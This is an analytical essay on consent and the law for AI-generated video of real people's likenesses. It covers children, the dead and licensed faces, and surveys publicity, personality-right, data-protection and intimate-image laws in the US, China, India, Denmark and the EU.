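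Benn rejects open-ended consent to sexual images, and the Notopoulos case shows why. Notopoulos had agreed to anything, but this use hadn't occurred to her when she changed the setting. A broad permission should therefore cover the ordinary uses a person would expect and exclude sexual ones, including disguised ones, unless the person has named them. A setting that sends each clip to the depicted person before anyone else sees it would help more than a longer list of banned content, since Notopoulos understood at a glance what a filter would miss.

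### Parents and children

Parents can make decisions for a child that nobody else can, including about invasive surgery, but Benn argues that they cannot consent to sexual images of the child. Nobody can consent to sex or pornography on another person's behalf, even for an unconscious adult who has named them as a proxy for medical decisions. The provider therefore has to refuse a request for sexual images of a child even if a parent has signed it.

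For a harmless clip, a parent's agreement seems good enough. A mother who animates a photo of her child blowing out birthday candles is making a family keepsake, as she does when she films the party. A party guest can't give that consent, however kind his intentions. Publishing the clip changes the mother's position, because a parent who earns money from clips of a five-year-old has her own interest in saying yes, and the child will have to live with the videos long after the parent stops profiting from them.

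A parent's permission should therefore cover only a small audience and end when the child is old enough to decide. Teenagers need a say before then. A clip that a father finds charming can humiliate his 16-year-old daughter, so both of them should agree to it.

The provider can't tell the mother from the guest, because both upload a photo of a child who is not the account holder and both can tick a box that says "parent". OpenAI's 2024 policy of refusing to animate any real child prevented the mother from making a harmless keepsake, but it didn't rely on users' claims about who they were.

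### The dead

De Ruiter would ask the next of kin, who knew the person best and have reason to protect their reputation. She admits that relatives sometimes disagree, especially when there is money in it. Wishes that people set down while alive should come first. The actor Robin Williams barred commercial use of his image and voice for 25 years after his death. For the grandfather's wedding photo, the obvious person to ask is the bride. If she is alive, she is both his widow and a depicted person. (Whether heirs can enforce their wishes in court is a separate matter, and families such as that of Martin Luther King Jr. have had to object to videos after the fact.)

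The Christopher Pelkey case tested how far a family's permission can extend. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, after ten people had spoken in Pelkey's support, his family played a video in which an AI version of him addressed the court. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* (2025) reported that the video began by disclosing that it was a recreation. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, in which the AI version told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness.

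Judge Todd Lang said that he "loved that AI" and that the forgiveness felt genuine. He then imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years, a year and a half more than prosecutors had requested. The family, speaking for themselves, had asked for the maximum, according to CBS News. This contrast with the AI's forgiveness could suggest that Wales honestly tried to write what her brother would have said rather than what she wanted. But she later said that she had meant to sway the judge.

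On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld a manslaughter conviction but threw out the sentence because an AI video of the victim, Pelkey, was unreliable, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes more of the opinion. The state had argued that the video reflected what Pelkey's sister, who was close to him, believed he would have said. In May, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family had also argued that the video was clearly credited to her and no different from other videos shown at sentencing. The judges disagreed, writing that the video came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister" and that it "erases the interpretive distance" between her belief and his own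 voice. Because the AI figure had called itself a true representation of Pelkey, they added, "No disclaimer could cure that error." They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video.

The video does well on de Ruiter's tests. Pelkey's closest relatives made it, viewers were told what it was, and nothing suggests that Pelkey would have minded. The court's concern was fairness to Horcasitas, and it did not rule on whether anyone had wronged Pelkey. A family's permission can cover a keepsake or a film for a memorial service, but it can't make a relative's guess count as the dead man's testimony when a judge is about to decide someone else's prison sentence.

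Wales told reporters that she is ready to read the same words herself at the new hearing, where everyone in the room would see that the sentiment is hers.

### Faces for rent

In China, demand for AI-generated short dramas has created a market in which ordinary people license their faces. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) reports that applicants upload close-ups from the front and side and full-body photos from the front, side and back. They verify their identity, set a price, say what kinds of content they will appear in and sign an agreement. They can earn about 100 yuan ($15) for a single short video, though some platforms set a minimum of 500 yuan. Professional actors may charge several thousand, and some listings reach 10,000.

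In principle, this is much better consent than a ticked box, because the depicted person takes part, proves who they are and chooses the content. It can also cover people who have since died. The veteran actor You Benchang, for example, authorised the use of his likeness and voice in an AI drama before his death.

The weak points of consent are duration, purpose and withdrawal. Li Yunkai, an intellectual property lawyer in Beijing, warns that one authorisation may cover several productions, training AI models and sub-licensing to companies the person has never heard of. Someone who agreed to play a shopkeeper in a drama could end up in a misleading advertisement. If a developer has already trained a model on the photos, ending the contract may not undo their use. Vargas (2026) likewise notes in *AI dramas need actors* that contracts may offer little protection once a reusable likeness leaves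 the marketplace.

The low price doesn't by itself make the consent invalid. People do tedious work for less. Producers also have little reason to pay more, because they can invent a face with careful prompting and demand is concentrated on celebrities and popular performers. But 100 yuan is a fee for one short video, and would be a very low price for permanent control of a face. A fair licence would tie each payment to a particular production and require new agreement for training or resale.

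How the marketplace delivers the face matters as much as the wording. If it hands over the photos, the buyer can put them into any video system, and that system's provider will see only an upload and a claim of permission. The advertising firm with the licensed actor's portrait is in the same position as this buyer. A marketplace that keeps the photos and generates each clip itself can check every request against the content the person agreed to, and can stop when the person withdraws consent.

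## Laws that give people control over their likeness

Someone whose photo a stranger has animated can have a good moral complaint and no legal one. Most of the law that might help her is older than image-to-video, and it comes from three places. The right of publicity, mainly a US doctrine, began as a remedy against advertisers who borrowed people's faces to sell goods. Personality rights, common in Europe and Asia, treat a face or voice as part of the person, whether or not anybody makes money from it. Data protection law treats her photo as information about her and puts duties on whoever processes it. (Rules on sexual deepfakes and on labelling AI content are a separate body of law.)

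Victims can use the right of publicity mostly against the user who publishes a clip, and data protection law mostly against the company whose system made it. Their chances of stopping a clip therefore depend on where they live and on whether they are acting against the user or the company.

### The right of publicity

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared on 25,000 posters for a brand of flour. After a public backlash, the state passed a law the next year. The law, still in force, forbids using a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) traces the US doctrine from Roberson's case. California's main statute, from 1971, similarly bars knowingly using someone's likeness in advertising or products. A successful plaintiff there gets the greater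 of $750 or actual damages, plus the profits from the use.

Roberson wasn't famous, and an ordinary person can still sue under both statutes, but only if the likeness was used for a commercial purpose. If a nurse's former boyfriend animates her staff photo to show her staggering drunkenly round a ward, and posts the clip to humiliate her, he has no commercial purpose. She would have to try defamation or a privacy claim instead.

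In advertising cases, courts interpret "identity" broadly. Bette Midler won $400,000 after Ford and its agency hired a backing singer to imitate her voice. An appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an ad showing a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board. An advertiser who animates a lookalike to evoke a celebrity takes a similar risk.

By 2020, 35 states recognised a right of publicity in some form. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, goes further than most of these laws. It protects a person's voice, real or simulated. It also lets a person sue someone who knowingly makes her voice or likeness available to the public without permission, even if no advertisement is involved, so the nurse would have a much better case there than in New York.

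The ELVIS Act also applies to toolmakers, but only those who distribute technology whose primary purpose is reproducing an identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorisation. It would cover an app sold for cloning country singers' voices, but probably not a general image-to-video system, even if thousands of users abused it every day, because people also use such systems to animate dogs and landscapes.

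Other recent laws deal with contracts. Under California's AB 2602, a clause that lets a digital replica replace a performer's in-person work is void if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the use and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. New York has a similar law. The advertising firm with the licensed actor's portrait might therefore have a signed contract that gives it no valid permission, and the provider couldn't tell this from the upload.

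All of these laws have to leave room for free speech. California's 1971 statute exempts news, public affairs and political campaigns, and Tennessee's exempts satire and commentary as far as the First Amendment protects them. The exemption for news has limits. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that had broadcast Hugo Zacchini's entire fifteen-second human cannonball act.

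### The NO FAKES bill

Congress has been trying to replace this patchwork with a single federal right. The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act is the fourth in roughly three years (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*). Senators introduced it on 20 May, and the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it on 18 June (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026) by a unanimous voice vote (Donaldson, 2026). The committee's amended text went onto the Senate calendar as S. 4591.

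On 30 September, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on the Senate floor when its co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn tried to advance it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). As of early December 2026, it is not law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

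The bill still shows what a broad coalition in Washington is willing to ask of AI companies. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or likeness, in a work where that person didn't actually perform or appear. A clip animated from a photo fits that definition well. The definition also covers a real recording whose "fundamental character" someone has materially altered. Every individual, famous or not, would have the right to control digital replicas of themselves, and the right wouldn't be limited to replicas used in advertisements.

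The rules on licences would settle several questions that a consent checkbox leaves open. While the person is alive, a licence can last at most ten years, and it must be in writing, be signed and describe the intended uses reasonably specifically. For someone under 18, the limit is five years, the licence ends when they turn 18, and a court must approve it. Licences under a union agreement that covers digital replicas are exempt from these conditions. The rules deal less fully with withdrawal of consent, and a replica made under a licence may stay in use after the licence ends, as long as the use fits the original terms.

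The exceptions cover news, documentaries, biographical works, and uses "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". A documentary loses its exception if the replica creates the false impression that the person took part. None of the exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

The bill places much lighter demands on toolmakers than on people who post clips. Someone who displays or distributes a replica is liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that the person depicted hasn't agreed. A company that offers a tool is liable only if the tool is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A system that will animate anybody's photo has a safe harbour because it doesn't single anyone out,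 while an app with a button for one particular singer would risk liability.

The bill treats the provider like a camera manufacturer, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison between a provider and a studio that forges pictures to order. There is a decent reason for this treatment, since making companies liable for every clip produced with their general tools might drive them to refuse all photos of people. But a provider would be just as protected from liability if it never asked about consent. If it also hosts clips for the public, it would have to remove an unauthorised one after a valid notice, and a site built on user uploads would have to remove later copies that match.

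The federal right would leave some state laws in place. In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, Senator Blackburn's office describes the bill as overriding future state laws on digital replicas, which suggests that older laws such as Tennessee's would remain in force.

### Personality rights in China and India

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects likeness as a personal right rather than a commercial interest. Article 1019 forbids making, using or publishing someone's likeness without consent unless the law provides otherwise. It also forbids falsifying a likeness with information technology. Because the article covers making a likeness, the former boyfriend would infringe the nurse's right by animating her photo, even if he never showed anyone the clip. California's publicity statute would allow him to do this for his own amusement.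 Article 1023 of the Chinese code extends the protection to voices.

The exceptions in Article 1020 include necessary use in news reporting, limited personal study and teaching, and acts that protect the public interest, but not satire.

The Code also helps people who license their likenesses for AI dramas. Courts must interpret ambiguous terms in a likeness licence in favour of the person depicted. That person can end a licence with no fixed duration at any time by giving reasonable notice, and can end a fixed-term licence early for a good reason. These rules weaken clauses that grant permanent rights to a face without making that clear, though they don't remove the face from a model already trained on it.

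Chinese providers have a further duty under the deep-synthesis rules, which took effect in January 2023 and cover software that generates or alters faces, voices and body movements. Article 14 requires a provider that offers face or voice editing to prompt its users to inform the person whose face or voice they are editing and to get that person's separate consent. "Separate consent" is a term from China's data protection law and means that the person must agree specifically to this use, so accepting general terms of service that mention it is not enough.

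Under this duty, the provider only has to tell users that they must get consent, so a notice or tick box at upload would seem to satisfy the wording. A related duty to verify users' real identities gives the rule some force, because a user who lies about a classmate's consent does so under a verified name.

Chinese courts can also hold the provider responsible. In a case that the Supreme People's Court published as a model in 2022, an app let users create "AI companions", and many of them built one from the name and photos of a well-known man surnamed He. The company argued that its users had supplied the material. The Beijing Internet Court found that the company had organised and encouraged this through its rules and algorithms, so it was more than a neutral technical service and had infringed his rights. An image-to-video provider that promotes templates for animating celebrities would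 have trouble arguing that its case is different.

Indian courts have built similar protection case by case from the constitutional right to privacy and older rules against passing off goods as someone else's. In September 2023, the Delhi High Court ordered defendants, some of them unidentified, to stop using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice for gain, including through AI and face morphing. The Bombay High Court issued an order protecting the singer Arijit Singh in 2024. The court held that offering a tool that turns any voice into a celebrity's without permission is itself a violation. US law usually doesn't go as far in holding toolmakers responsible.

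These orders are quick and can be sweeping, but they are weak evidence of settled law because most are interim and judges often grant them before the other side has appeared. Nearly all the applicants are famous and can pay for a High Court case. The judges have left some room for humour. In 2024 the Delhi court protected the actor Jackie Shroff against several commercial uses but declined to block a YouTube video that cast him as a comic tough guy, because of the effect on free expression.

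### Denmark's likeness bill

Denmark wants to add a likeness right to its copyright law. In June 2025, the Danish Ministry of Culture published an agreement between the government and six other parties that proposed a general protection against sharing realistic digital imitations of people, and an extra one for performing artists. Under the draft law's rule for performers, as translated in *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025), nobody may make a realistic imitation of a performance "available to the public" without the performer's consent. The general rule, section 73a, protects everyone's physical characteristics in the same way.

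The start date has slipped repeatedly. Teilmann-Lock gives 31 March 2026, while EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, expected July. Denmark had to notify the draft to the European Commission, which sent comments on 3 February, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). Denmark introduced the bill on 8 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it could take effect at the turn of the year, so Danes don't yet have the right in early December. Somebody turned a photo of Stampe herself into a video without her consent, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

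Denmark's proposed right concerns sharing. Someone who animates a friend's photo and plays the clip at home would not infringe it, and neither, on the draft's wording, would the company that made the clip and delivered it only to that person. EPRS explains that the bill would put pressure on companies to remove unauthorised imitations by making them illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The person depicted could then send a platform a notice, and the platform would have to deal with it. At present, that person has to explain why a clip is illegal, which is difficult if no law plainly forbids it.

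Satire, parody and political or social criticism stay lawful unless the clip is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. Justitia, a Danish legal think tank, is concerned that Danish law doesn't clearly define "misinformation", which could leave satirists unsure of where they stand, according to a parliamentary question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, the culture committee's papers. The concern is fair, because satire often contains a falsehood and the people it offends are likely to call it dangerous. Still, the requirement of serious danger should protect a clip of a minister auctioning off the parliament building, while a believable clip of her closing the banks would fall outside the exception for satire.

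Others object to the choice of copyright. A question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) cites the law professor Bernt Hugenholtz, who thinks the idea is right but the legal framework is wrong. The question asks why a law meant to restrain sharing belongs in copyright law, which traditionally encourages sharing through licences and payment. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) also discusses this choice in its critique of section 73a. Thinking of a right as property encourages people to sell it, and the Chinese drama marketplaces show how cheaply they may do so. Copyright does have a practical advantage, because platforms already have staff and software for removing infringing files.

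### Data protection and face scans

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recognisable photo of a living person is personal data, and so is a clip made from it. Anyone who processes it needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own interests. The person can ask for a copy, object to the processing, demand erasure, complain to a regulator and sue for compensation. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

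The regulation doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", so it doesn't cover the man who makes a surfing clip for his friend's birthday. It does apply if he puts the clip on an open web page. The EU's Court of Justice set this limit in 2003 in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had written online about her colleagues.

The exemption covers only the user. According to a recital, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. So for a private keepsake, the provider has duties to the depicted person and the requester has none, which is roughly the reverse of NO FAKES. The provider will usually rely on legitimate interests, and the balance against the depicted person's interests is easier to defend for a birthday surprise than for a humiliating clip. However, the depicted person can only object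 to a clip, or use her other rights, if she knows it exists.

In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the operator of a Romanian classified-ads site shared responsibility for the personal data in a fake advertisement, which offered a woman's sexual services and included her photos and telephone number. Before publishing advertisements with sensitive data, the operator had to check whether the advertiser was the person shown, and refuse the advertisement if the advertiser was someone else and couldn't show that person's explicit consent. The operator couldn't rely on the EU's immunity for hosts to avoid these duties. The case concerned a marketplace and data about a person's sex life, so it doesn't oblige a video provider to verify every portrait. But a company that generates the images itself would find it hard to argue that it is less involved with them than a classified-ads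 site is with its advertisements.

The GDPR is even stricter when a company uses biometric data to identify someone uniquely, which generally requires explicit consent. An ordinary photo doesn't count as biometric until software processes it for identification. Animating a woman's face may therefore involve no biometric identification, while comparing it with a gallery of celebrities probably does, even though the comparison is meant to protect people from unwanted clips.

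Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. The act exempts photographs, but several courts have held that it covers scans computed from them. People can sue without proving any injury beyond the violation, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a class action over its photo-tagging feature.

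Clayton Zellmer's case is closer to that of a depicted person. He had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him, and the company's software computed a "face signature" from each to check whether he matched any user. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2024 because the signatures could not identify him. By that reasoning, the numerical code that a video model makes from a photo probably falls outside the Act too, as long as nobody can use it to identify the person. That reasoning would not exclude a face template kept for matching. Because the Act regulates the scan and not the resulting picture, it has no exception for parody and offers no help against a clip that a company made without a scan.

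A provider can satisfy both laws more easily with consent verification, in which a live recording shows that the depicted person took part, than with a celebrity filter. Because the person is at the camera, the provider can ask them to agree to the face match before running it.

### Whether US platform immunity covers generated clips

Even when a US law gives someone a claim, the video system's provider may try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Since 1996, it has prevented courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user uploads a defamatory video to a website, the victim can sue the user but usually not the site. But under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a content provider and gets no immunity for it.

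It remains unsettled whether the requester or the video system's operator is legally responsible for creating the clip. The requester supplies a photo and perhaps ten words. A fifteen-second video at 25 frames a second has 375 frames, and the requester supplied at most one of them. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting other people's material and would not be protected by Section 230, which shields online services from liability for content that others provide. The Court decided the case without ruling on that point.

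Providers can also argue for immunity, because courts have long protected neutral tools and have asked whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. If a user types a false confession and has a neighbour's image speak it, the libel is in the user's words. The argument is much weaker if the user writes "make her say something shameful" and the model composes the confession. It is also weak against a likeness claim, because the complaint is about the lifelike performance, which the model produced. Immunity for generated video therefore looks doubtful, but less so where the user dictated the harmful part.

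Section 230 also does not affect intellectual property law, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that includes state publicity rights. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia news presenter, found a shop's security-camera picture of herself in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The Third Circuit let her claim proceed in 2021 because it considered the right of publicity to be intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had held in 2007 that only federal intellectual property qualifies. NO FAKES would avoid that disagreement because, according to Donaldson, it would create a federal intellectual property right.

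### After death

How long a likeness right lasts after death varies by US state. Rijo gives 20 years for Virginia, 70 for California, 100 for Oklahoma and potentially no limit for Tennessee. Where the person lived can determine whether their estate has the right at all. Marilyn Monroe's estate had told the tax authorities that she was a New York resident, and in 2012 a federal appeals court held the estate to that statement. New York recognised no posthumous likeness right when she died, so the estate couldn't claim California's.

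Most of these rights protect the commercial value of a dead person's likeness rather than how the person is remembered. California's covers only people whose likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died. A 2024 amendment, AB 1836, extended it to digital replicas, with damages of at least $10,000. Since 2021, New York has protected some deceased performers against digital replicas for 40 years after death. Estates without a clear claim have to rely on the provider's goodwill. Rosenberg's *Forgiveness Before Permission* describes how OpenAI let Sora users depict dead celebrities and, after many disrespectful clips of Martin Luther King Jr. appeared, offered to block depictions of figures whose representatives asked.

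The NO FAKES Act would give everyone's heirs control over the person's likeness for ten years after death. Heirs could then renew the right five years at a time, for up to 70 years, but only by showing that they had authorised public use of the likeness in commerce. Families who just want privacy would therefore lose the right first. That seems backwards for a law meant to protect ordinary people, though it does stop forgotten claims from lasting for generations.

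Elsewhere, some laws protect the family's interests more than the likeness's commercial value, and others end protection at death. In China, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over harm to the person's likeness, and more distant relatives can sue only if none of them survive. The Danish draft extended protection for 50 years from the end of the year of death. The Delhi High Court held in 2023 that the actor Sushant Singh Rajput's publicity rights ended when he died. The GDPR covers only living people, although Denmark applies it for ten years after death.

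### The politician and the grandfather in three jurisdictions

To compare these laws on the same facts, we assume that both clips are posted on a public web page. The clip of the minister auctioning off the parliament building has a visible label that marks it as satire. The grandfather was a bus driver who died in 2012, his likeness never had any commercial value, and his bride is still alive. The Danish row assumes that the bill takes effect as drafted.

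| Jurisdiction | The politician | The grandfather | The provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Almost certainly lawful, as obvious parody and not advertising | Lawful without the family's permission, and the bride has no publicity claim either | Little exposure for either clip; Section 230 matters only if someone has a claim |
| China | Probably unlawful without her consent, since satire has no exception | Close relatives can sue if the clip harms his likeness; the bride must consent to her own | Must verify the user's identity and prompt for separate consent; a court may hold it liable if it encouraged misuse |
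| Denmark | Lawful unless it is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others | Posting needs permission for him until the end of 2062, and the bride's for her; private viewing needs neither | Must deal with removal notices if it hosts the clip; has GDPR duties to the minister and the bride |

Legal protection for the minister's clip depends heavily on how believable it is. In 1988 the US Supreme Court protected a crude magazine parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell because no reasonable reader could have taken it as fact. A sober clip of a minister announcing that the banks will close has no such defence. She could sue for defamation in California if it damaged her reputation, but as a public official she would have to prove that whoever published it knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A man who invented the announcement and passed it off as news plainly knew it was false.

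The grandfather's own rights have limited effect on the wedding photo. If the grandson keeps the clip to himself, the laws of California and Denmark don't restrict him. In China, he still needs consent from the bride, his grandmother, before he makes it, but he can ask her directly.

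## Laws on intimate images, labelling and the duties of toolmakers

Legislators in Washington, Brussels and London have written separate rules for non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. If the nurse's former boyfriend animates her staff photo so that she appears to undress, she can rely on these rules even if no law gives her a right in her own face.

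An intimate clip animated from a real person's photo can involve four acts: making it, sharing it, hosting it and supplying the system that generated it. Laws against making or sharing such clips can send the user to prison, but they don't oblige the company that supplies the system to change its filters. Duties on hosts and suppliers do affect that company directly. A host's duties concern clips that other people can see, while a supplier's duties apply before a clip exists.

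| Law | Making | Sharing | Hosting | Supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | – | Crime | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | – |
| AI Act ban (EU) | Forbidden for professional users | – | – | Forbidden if the tool is built for it or lacks safeguards |
| AI Act labelling duty (EU) | – | Visible label, for professional users | – | Machine-readable mark in the file |
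| Digital Services Act (EU) | – | – | Action on notices; risk assessment by the largest platforms | – |
| Sexual offences law (UK) | Crime, as is asking someone to make it | Crime | – | Offence announced in December 2025 |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | – | – | Risk assessment, prevention and removal | – |

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the offence is "knowingly publishing" intimate images without consent, whether authentic or synthetic. The statute calls a synthetic image a digital forgery if it shows an identifiable person and a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic one. A distinguishing mark can be enough to identify someone, so the Act could protect a man with a heron tattoo even if his face is out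 of frame.

When the victim is an adult, prosecutors also have to show that the publication harmed her or that the publisher meant it to. The Act exempts matters of public concern and anything she had voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act also covers threats to publish, but not making a clip and keeping it. A defendant might also argue that a clip with a large "AI-generated" label can't be mistaken for an authentic one, although the label does little for the woman in the clip.

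The duties on platforms began a year later, on 19 May 2026. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and its duplicates within 48 hours or face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) describes these platforms as services "primarily providing a forum for user-generated content". The statute also covers businesses that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery. The duties clearly apply to a social network and probably apply to an app with a public feed of generated videos, but they probably don't apply to a system that returns each clip only to the person who asked for it.

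Removal works less well against generated clips than against stolen photos. The duty to remove extends to "known identical copies", according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). But a video model produces a different clip each time it runs, so whoever made a removed clip can replace it within minutes with one that matches no known copy. The person depicted then has to find the new clip and send another request.

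Although two days is a long time for a real victim, the deadline also encourages platforms to remove too much. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful image but is immune if it takes down a lawful one in good faith. A minister who dislikes a satirical clip could describe it as intimate in a removal request, and a cautious platform with two days to decide might comply.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platform duties. It opened a website for complaints, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), and sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools remove the clothes from a person in a photo. The FTC objected that these companies gave victims no way to request removal. Read literally, that objection could be met by adding a request form while still offering the tool. However, the FTC's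 template letter also cites a 2018 case in which the agency treated disclosing intimate images without consent as a breach of its general consumer protection statute, so it has a second route to enforcement. No lawsuit under the new Act seems to have followed by early December 2026.

### What the EU ban prohibits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) targets the tool itself by adding two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden AI practices. Both points have applied since 2 December 2026.

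Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to this. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. Consent is irrelevant under point (bb), and the only exception is for conduct that national law permits, such as police work or legitimate testing of a system's safeguards.

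A provider may not put such a system on the EU market or into service in either of two situations:

1. Producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent it and correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

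The first describes a nudify app. The second is the one that matters for a general image-to-video system, because any model that can render a moving human body could foreseeably render it naked.

The rule for users is narrower, applying only to a "deployer" who uses a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use, so the ban can apply to an advertising agency but not to a former boyfriend acting privately. Punishing him is left to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sexual deepfakes, but it requires an offence only where someone makes the material accessible to the public.

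Under the regulation's recitals, which guide interpretation but don't bind on their own, a clip can count as realistic even if the setting is absurd or the body doesn't match the person's real one. If the body had to match, the ban could miss clips made from head-and-shoulders portraits, because the model always invents the body. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban.

Partly nude images also fall outside point (ba) if they don't reveal the genitals, anus, pubic area, bare buttocks or a woman's bare breasts. A clip that puts the nurse in a bikini and has her pose for the camera is lawful under that point unless what she does is sexually explicit. The fetish video that Katie Notopoulos found of herself looking pregnant would probably be lawful too. Both would still wrong the woman shown, so a provider that copied the EU's definition into its own rules would permit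 much of what people complain about.

Animating an existing nude photo is harder to classify. Under paragraph 1b, brightening such a picture or changing its background doesn't count as prohibited manipulation, as long as the edit neither exposes more of the body nor alters any sexual activity. But image-to-video systems create hundreds of new frames, and if the person turns round in them, the video exposes parts of the body that the photo didn't show. Providers would be unwise to rely on this exception.

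### Safeguards for a general video model

To stay outside the second situation, a provider needs effective safeguards. Examples in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. No single measure is compulsory. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. They must also account for foreseeable ways to bypass them, and the provider must fix any failures it learns of.

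"Demonstrably" means that a provider needs test results as well as a policy. "Reproducible" is more difficult because the output is partly random. Suppose that a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts to undress someone in a photo and that the attempts are independent. A user who tries 100 times then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once, even though each attempt has only a 1% chance. It therefore makes more sense to ask what a determined user can get from an account than how often a single prompt works. On that reading, limits on repeated attempts matter as much as the filter's accuracy.

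Point (ba) protects only identifiable people, so the ban doesn't cover sexual clips of invented adults. It does cover sexual clips of invented children, because point (bb) has no such limit. Providers can't make much use of the exemption for invented adults, because detectors confuse real and generated faces far too often and a requester can pass a real person off as an invention. For most general systems, the simplest course is to refuse any photorealistic request that would expose the intimate parts of a person in an uploaded photo, which few legitimate users would notice. A company that wants to sell sexual content has a heavier burden, because the recitals call for "reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person" for systems intended to produce it. A box ticked by the requester doesn't demonstrate that consent.

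Before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that a ban could go too far, especially for open-source AI. It argued that providers who take appropriate precautions shouldn't be liable when someone else bypasses them. The final text comes close to this position, since one successful attack doesn't make a well-protected system illegal. For open-weight models, the recitals call only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the model. These measures may amount to very little in practice, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

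*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure, even though the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. The haste may explain why the Commission was still consulting on guidelines when the ban began.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, that consultation runs until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps from spreading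 through their services.

A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the law, but the operators who ignore it are likely to be the ones European regulators find hardest to reach.

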